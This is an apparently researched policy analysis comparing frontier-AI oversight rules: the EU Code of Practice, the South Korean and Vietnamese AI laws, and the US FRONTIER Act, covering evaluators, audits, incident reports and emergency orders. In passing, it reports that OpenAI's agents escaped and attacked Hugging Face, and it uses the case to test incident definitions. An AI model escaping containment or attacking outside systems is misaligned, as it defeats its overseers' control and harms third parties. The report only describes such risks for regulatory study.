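| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
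| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### The Commission's power to look inside

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A draft of the Commission's procedural rules also listed model weights, internal access and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to Digital Watch's *European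 Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

On paper, these powers are stronger than an Illinois auditor's, because the regulator, not the developer, picks the evaluator and decides what to ask for. But evaluations are discretionary, so a developer in the EU may never face one, whereas a developer in Illinois can expect an audit every year. The powers had been in effect for only four months in early December 2026.

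The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The office's officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors to help monitor compliance. The Illinois law, by contrast, does not mention interviews. However, the officials can inspect only premises in the EU, and the best-known American developers have their headquarters elsewhere.

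### Outside evaluation before release

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must test the model themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it.

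An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. This is stricter than the Illinois ban on financial interests, because it might exclude a firm that relies on one developer for most of its income. Evaluators also need relevant expertise and proper information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see.

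In return, the developer must give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version of it with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, so that it cannot learn what the tests contain.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial increases, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. For example, if a company puts its flagship through the full process in March, a cheaper, weaker model released in June could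 qualify, but a more capable flagship released in September would normally need outside evaluators again.

A model released before July 2025 can also be a reference model, even if no outsider evaluated it. This matters little at the frontier, where new models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, but it could exempt many smaller models.

The other exception applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no reputable evaluator would accept. But it would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, and terms that gave the developer control over the findings would not meet the code's definition of independence.

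The developer decides whether to release the model, and evaluators cannot veto that decision. The developer tells the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced it.

The first draft of the code gave regulators a larger role. It called for expert testing by both the AI Office and third parties before release, The Decoder reported. The final version lets developers choose their evaluators.

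### What the regulator and the public learn

The AI Office normally receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Illinois officials, by contrast, are entitled only to the redacted audit report.

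The public gets less information than in Illinois. Developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Evaluators can decide whether to publish their own findings, subject to confidentiality agreements, so outsiders may learn more from them than from the developer.

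Signatories to the code must also file more incident reports than the American state laws require. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, and they must later add an analysis of the causes. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much more easily than California's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer might still argue that an unreleased model was outside the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

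### The promise not to retaliate

After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. Here too, models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This covers both halves of a research safe harbour, since suing a researcher would be legal retaliation and closing their account would presumably be technical retaliation. The clause never mentions "good faith". Instead, it protects evaluators as long as they:

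- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and handle any they come across with care
- do not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- do not use findings to threaten the developer, its users or others
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

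Specific conditions are easier to apply than a general test of good faith, and the word "intentionally" protects a researcher who crashes a service by accident. The last condition also limits the developer, which cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, for example if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Biological weapons research could often fall under this exception, and the developer is the first to judge whether it applies.

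The clause's main weakness is that it protects only "the independent external evaluators", which in context most naturally means those the company has selected for access. A student who finds a dangerous jailbreak through an ordinary account would probably not qualify. Once in a dispute with the company, the student could argue that the code's definition of "independent external" does not mention selection, and that signatories are meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose.

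Even a selected evaluator is protected only by a company's promise, which cannot bind prosecutors or other companies. Evaluators might also struggle to enforce that promise in court, because the code does not say that they can. Whistleblowers on a company's staff have even less assurance, because the code lists not retaliating against them only as an example of a "healthy risk culture".

The Act itself offers little more protection. Its exemption for research before a model goes on the market lifts only the Act's own duties and does not protect anyone who tests another company's product. The Omnibus states that its new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance with the ban where national law provides a defence, so testers would still depend on national criminal law.

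### Who signed and what signing means

Most leading Western developers have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 full signatories, fewer than the 26 or so that Kroet (2025) reported at the launch:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
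- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Under Article 55, a developer whose model has systemic risk can follow the code, comply with an official European standard once one exists, or show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta might, for instance, try to persuade the Commission that its internal testing is rigorous enough to meet the duty to evaluate its models.

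A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the Act. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so regulators need not assume that a company following one complies with the law. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal implementing act. The code still matters because the Commission has judged it an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) told signatories that the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether they followed the code. A company that signed and then skipped an outside evaluation without a valid exception would therefore risk an investigation, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself.

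### Weaker than an audit or a legal safe harbour

The code's outside evaluations are technical tests of models, not audits of companies. Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, checking both whether they followed the framework and whether it is good enough. These checks closely resemble a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, but the company may do both itself. Illinois requires an outside party to do the compliance audit but does not require an adequacy assessment.

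Evaluators under the code still measure what a model can do, which an Illinois audit can miss. In the earlier example of a developer that sets its biological threshold at ten stages, an Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer kept its promise. Under the code, the AI Office would see both the threshold and the evaluator's measurement of the model's capabilities.

Practice may fall short of the code. Anthropic had already signed it when outside evaluators got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was not necessarily a breach, because the code gives 20 business days as an example rather than a fixed minimum. The Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code at the time.

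For researchers, the code is stronger than most voluntary policies because companies that sign it promise free access to a version of the model with few safeguards and accept a limit on how long they can delay publication. It is weaker than a legal safe harbour because it probably covers only people the company has chosen, and it does not bind companies that have not signed.

### Critics on both sides

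The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission answers that signing is voluntary and companies can prove compliance in other ways. That is legally correct, but Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which puts pressure on companies that would rather not sign. The Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Commission can reasonably regard independent testing as part of it, though a developer could object that the code demands outside evaluators and the Act does not.

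Some of the most detailed criticism from supporters of stronger oversight comes from the experts who led the drafting. They call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but doubt that the Commission can enforce it. In July 2025 they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster hiring. They also recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel and a unit to track frontier AI developments, because nobody at the AI Office had that job.

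The Omnibus partly addresses the first complaint by stating that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it gives no figure and makes the allocation subject to the EU's normal budget process. Staffing matters more under the code than under a law that relies on publication, because few others can read the unredacted reports and spot what the AI Office misses.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a more favourable view and suggests that the chapter could shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. Large developers usually sell the same models in Europe and America, so they could also draw on evaluations done for the EU in the transparency reports that American states require. They must say in those reports how far outside evaluators were involved, which would give the American public some information about work that the EU's rules let companies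 keep largely confidential.

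## National AI laws in South Korea, Vietnam and other countries

South Korea and Vietnam brought broad AI laws into force in early 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, both laws place the heaviest duties on uses of AI that could do serious harm. Vietnam requires outside certification for a few kinds of system, while certification in South Korea is voluntary. Neither country requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

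### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* groups the Act's duties into transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and governance for high-impact systems.

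Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label the output of generative systems. These labels can help people recognise synthetic videos, but they don't include information about how the developer tested the model.

"High-impact" AI means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields. CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists these fields, which include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. Companies that provide such systems must manage their risks, keep them under human supervision and document what they have done.

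The Act leaves the definition of a frontier system to regulations. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure used in California, New York and Illinois, and adds criteria based on risk. A model can therefore exceed the threshold in those states without qualifying as a frontier system in South Korea. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise the accompanying decree largely as drafted.

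Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, prepare for incidents and submit the results to the ministry. The Act does not require them to publish these results, whereas California relies mainly on publication. A frontier model used for hiring or medical care may have to meet both the safety and the high-impact duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

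### Voluntary certification and deferred fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require an outside audit of any developer or system. Companies with high-impact AI need only try to obtain certification and to assess the effects on people's rights. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry plans to encourage these efforts with advice and financial support.

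The ministry can inspect companies itself, and the Act provides for a state AI safety institute. A company can be fined for refusing an inspection, disobeying an order to correct a violation or failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). It can also be fined for failing to tell users about AI. But a frontier developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it refuses a ministry order to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

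The ministry is generally deferring both these fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply, and the ministry rejected calls to suspend them. However, without routine investigations, outsiders have little way to tell whether companies are complying.

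IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It calls the grace period "multi-year", but the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* promised only a minimum of one year. The grace period could therefore end as early as January 2027, and will last multiple years only if the ministry extends it. The article's criticism of the penalties is stronger, because even the maximum fine would be negligible for a leading developer.

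Legislators have already amended the Act, mainly to promote the industry. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm note, explains that changes taking effect on 21 July 2026 encourage public bodies to use AI and widen support for people who have trouble accessing it. Companies were still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, according to the South Korean newspaper Edaily (2026).

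Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to a South Korean news report (Ahn, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Others would loosen the rules, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. None of the nine, as Ahn describes them, would require an outside audit.

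### Vietnam's risk classes

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025. The law's safeguards for high-risk systems draw on the EU and South Korea, and its measures to promote AI resemble Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into three risk classes. A high-risk system could significantly damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. The law has no separate class for frontier models, so the computing power used to train a chatbot would not trigger extra tests, even if the chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon.

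Providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own names, classify the systems themselves. For medium- and high-risk systems, they must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch. The ministry can require a new classification or suspend a system if it finds the provider was dishonest. But a provider that wrongly treats its system as low-risk does not have to notify anyone, so the error may leave no official record. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

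The transparency duties are similar to South Korea's. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI and must put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video. Anyone who uses AI professionally to imitate a real person's voice or appearance must label the result.

Vietnam also requires reports of serious incidents, including those "likely to cause" significant damage. This wording could cover near misses that California's law leaves out. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up report within 15 days.

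### Who tests high-risk systems in Vietnam

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone uses it, and again after significant changes. The assessor checks the provider's risk management, data, technical documents and logs, and whether people can supervise the system and intervene. Some systems must be assessed by a body that the state has registered or recognised, while providers may assess the rest themselves or hire such a body.

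The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names 46 kinds of high-risk system, of which only a handful need outside certification. These include systems that:

- make final decisions on who benefits from policies for ethnic minorities
- stop benefit payments automatically on suspicion of fraud
- classify people by ethnicity or religion so that officials can take measures against them or inspect them
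- identify people biometrically on a large scale for certain civil court cases.

Providers can assess all 31 of the transport systems on the list themselves, including AI that clears aircraft for take-off without a controller's approval, though aviation regulators may impose their own tests. Most of the systems that need outside certification make decisions about citizens' rights, so the requirement seems designed more to protect against the state misusing AI than to prevent the deadliest failures.

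Many entries apply only if the system acts without human approval. A bank's lending software, for example, qualifies only if it makes the final decision without a credit officer's independent approval and the loan exceeds a threshold set by the central bank. The bank could therefore take its software off the list by having an officer approve each loan. This approval is a safeguard only if the officer examines the applications rather than accepting every recommendation.

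Assessors must be independent and technically capable, and the state must supervise them periodically. The law does not define when an assessor is too dependent on a client. It offers start-ups and small companies help with the cost, which could make self-assessment less attractive to them.

If a high-risk system causes damage, the organisation using it must compensate the victim even if the system passed the assessment and everyone followed the rules, with exceptions such as emergencies. The organisation can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this in advance.

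The law does not protect independent researchers who test AI systems, and it forbids people from "abusing" research, testing or evaluation to break other laws. A researcher who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards could still argue that the test was legitimate, but the law has no good-faith defence.

### How much Vietnam left to decrees

Vietnam's AI law took effect before many of the rules needed to apply it existed. The law requires providers to notify the ministry through a portal, which did not launch until the end of August (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026).

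| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Law takes effect |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142, with detailed rules on classification and incident reports, takes effect |
| 15 August 2026 | List of high-risk systems takes effect |
| 28 August 2026 | Notification portal opens |
| 1 March 2027 | Most listed systems already in use must comply before this date |
| 1 September 2027 | Listed systems already in use in healthcare, education and finance must comply before this date |

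Listed systems that launch within six months of 15 August 2026 also have until March 2027, so the new certification rules will have little effect before then. In June 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the government had not yet published further guidance on carrying out conformity assessments. The law sets no fines and leaves administrative penalties to the government.

Decree 142 also narrows the law by letting certain systems for internal use fall outside the high-risk and medium-risk classes, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. California's reporting duties, by contrast, cover models used internally.

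### Japan's law and China's administrative rules

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, requires little of companies. It sets up a government AI strategy headquarters and provides for a national plan, and companies are expected to cooperate with official policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and offer guidance, but the Act does not impose fines or require audits or safety reports. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI companies.

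China places many more duties on companies, but mainly through administrative measures, which ministries can issue and revise without a legislative vote. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside body.

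Unlike the frontier laws in the United States, these checks focus heavily on content, including material the government considers a threat to national unity or socialist values. A model could pass them without anyone outside the company testing whether it might escape human control.

Since September 2025, administrative measures in China have required two kinds of label on AI-generated content: one that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general statutory commitment to AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the detailed duties remain in the administrative measures.

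### The United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Australia

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will promote the compact when it leads the G20 in 2027. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, so the statement gave developers no new legal duties.

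Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister who reasonably suspected a violation require a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits every year, whether or not a violation is suspected.

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, and the bill then needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on people's rights. Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, including conformity assessments, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead.

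### South Korea and Vietnam compared

| Country | Required outside audit | Transparency duty | Research safe harbour | Legal status | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | Tell users about generative and high-impact AI; label generated content | None | Statute, with a decree | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam | No general audit; outside certification for a few listed high-risk systems | Tell users they are dealing with AI; mark generated content; notify the ministry of medium-risk and high-risk systems | None | Statute, with a decree and a list of high-risk systems | 1 March 2026; list from 15 August 2026 |

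## The United States Congress: the FRONTIER Act

Congress has enacted no law that requires frontier developers to undergo audits, publish safety frameworks or report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require all three. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. Its audit requirement is much like the one in Illinois, but it would also require an outside judgement of whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough, which no American state requires. In November Trahan proposed revisions to two of the bill's most disputed features, the choice of evaluators and its effect on state laws.

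### Three tiers of developer

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI. Both figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report for each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
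| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

California, New York and Illinois use only a revenue threshold, set at $500 million a year. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI but had only $60 million in revenue would escape most of the duties in those states but count as large under the federal bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, presents the bill's spending test as a way to spare smaller companies.

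However, a company has to meet both conditions. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would have to produce a transparency report only once it let outsiders use a model. The bill is therefore weakest for a company that uses its best models only internally.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

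The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It includes theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt, and loss of control of a model. Under this wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape and attack on Hugging Face. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, still wanted to add language on containment after that breach.

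### The annual compliance audit

A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor within a year of enactment and every year after that. Most of the clause follows the Illinois law closely, including the ban on financial interests, the contents of the report and the 30-day deadline for publishing it. But the federal bill would give the auditor a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, so a developer could not easily refuse interviews with its staff.

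The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one, covering only compliance with the developer's own framework. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, to stop developers from writing frameworks too vague to violate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states that frameworks must conform to these requirements. The bill's clause on frameworks does not mention them, though a court would probably treat "minimum requirements" as binding.

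As in Illinois, the framework and audit duties would begin together, so the first auditor might have little to examine.

### The "acceptable levels" test

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" for the models it sells and those it uses internally. The bill defines this as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to consider how likely and how large the benefits and the risk are.

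Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. If the IVO counts each death as a $10 million loss, which is within the range US agencies use for cost-benefit analysis, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Assessors can seldom tell from present tests which probability is closer to the truth, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

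The test also does not require cheap precautions once a model has passed. In the first case, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would avert $500 million in expected losses, but the developer would not have to adopt it. The test would also allow a more profitable model to pose more risk, even if the people in danger got little of the benefit.

A defender of the test could reply that any workable standard must tolerate some risk, and that US regulators routinely weigh costs against benefits. The bill also calls for regulations on how IVOs carry out assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to narrow the disagreement between IVOs. Those regulations would have to settle questions the bill leaves open, such as whose benefits count and how to treat a very unlikely disaster.

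### How an assessor gets and loses a licence

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers correct their failings, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

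The developer would still choose and pay the IVO, and an IVO would probably have even fewer possible clients than an Illinois auditor. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and calls for annual reports on the market from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. It could also lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

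In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King argues that licensing assessors is better than writing technical standards into law, because assessors can change their methods as models change. This is persuasive for a technology whose tests go out of date within months. But the approach depends heavily on the office that approves the plans, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes that office. The bill authorises no money for it, and the fees the office may charge developers cover only the cost of registration.

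Assessments would start well after the audits. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to one with spare capacity. If that licence came in April 2028, the deadline would be April 2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

### Thirty days from report to response

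The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavourable one.

| Day | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the IVO's report |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended corrections |
| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate (seven days after receiving it) |
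| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report |

If the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to issue a supplemental report, and the developer has seven days to respond. If the IVO finds a failing that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

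The July text leaves a gap between these two outcomes. Suppose the IVO concludes on day 21 that the developer's response is inadequate but that catastrophe is not imminent. The bill penalises developers for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing deadlines or misleading the government, but not for rejecting an IVO's advice. Future regulations might require corrections in some circumstances, but the only clause that suggests this is in the part about licensing IVOs. Without such regulations, the government would have to rely on publicity.

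### Fines for developers and immunity for assessors

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that refused an IVO access to its staff for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million. That is 0.6% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue that a company must exceed to count as very large. A company with something serious to hide might pay it. But the Attorney General, or any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, could also ask a court to order the developer to give access.

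The bill would give licensed IVOs a liability shield. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by their "willful misconduct". A company that lost $2 billion in property could not sue the IVO. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires a wrongful purpose, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

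Victims would have to prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents, where evidence of a wrongful purpose would most likely be, until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance would win automatically.

Without some protection, there might be few organisations willing to do the work, since no assessor could pay the damages from a disaster with a million victims and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. A cap on damages would have solved the same problem while keeping some financial penalty for negligence. Under the bill, the main sanction for a negligent IVO is the loss of its licence. The immunity does not cover developers or the auditors who check compliance.

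### Who reviews the redactions

A developer may redact the public version of an IVO's report on much the same grounds as the state laws allow. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the full report in private.

Illinois has no comparable procedure for reviewing redactions. The FRONTIER Act does not say what happens after a finding that a developer redacted too much, but the developer could face the daily penalty for publishing an improperly redacted report. Journalists and researchers cannot request a review, and the bill exempts IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

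The review covers only IVO reports. For compliance audits, one clause requires that officials receive the redacted report, and another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Together, these clauses probably mean that the Under Secretary receives the full audit report and the Attorney General receives only the redacted one.

### Emergency orders

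The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

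The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. In the meantime, courts can block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, though they can review final orders. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order specifies otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could avoid a suspension by releasing a slightly altered version.

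The bill defines the trigger less clearly than the procedure. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. Read literally, the definition covers a small but real danger that exists today, even if an IVO has found that the model's benefits outweigh it. A court would probably expect something more urgent, but the definition gives the Secretary a lot of discretion.

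### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. Its rules for large developers applied to those with more than $500 million in gross revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

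The draft would also have written into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would have developed voluntary security guidelines and standards. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and gives its powers to the new Under Secretary.

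Preemption drew the strongest criticism. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that as written it would displace so many state laws that it would do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

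Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. They had narrowed the preemption clause and replaced the revenue threshold with the tests of revenue and spending. The draft had included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but ARI, an advocacy group, criticised the new bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblower protections would help an IVO with access to staff, because employees who fear dismissal are less likely to answer its questions candidly.

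### The November revisions and two rival bills

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. It would let states keep stronger laws, and the government would assign evaluators to developers and could order developers to correct failings. These orders would add a step between a critical report and an emergency suspension, which the July text lacked.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, and would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies'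 work. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text.

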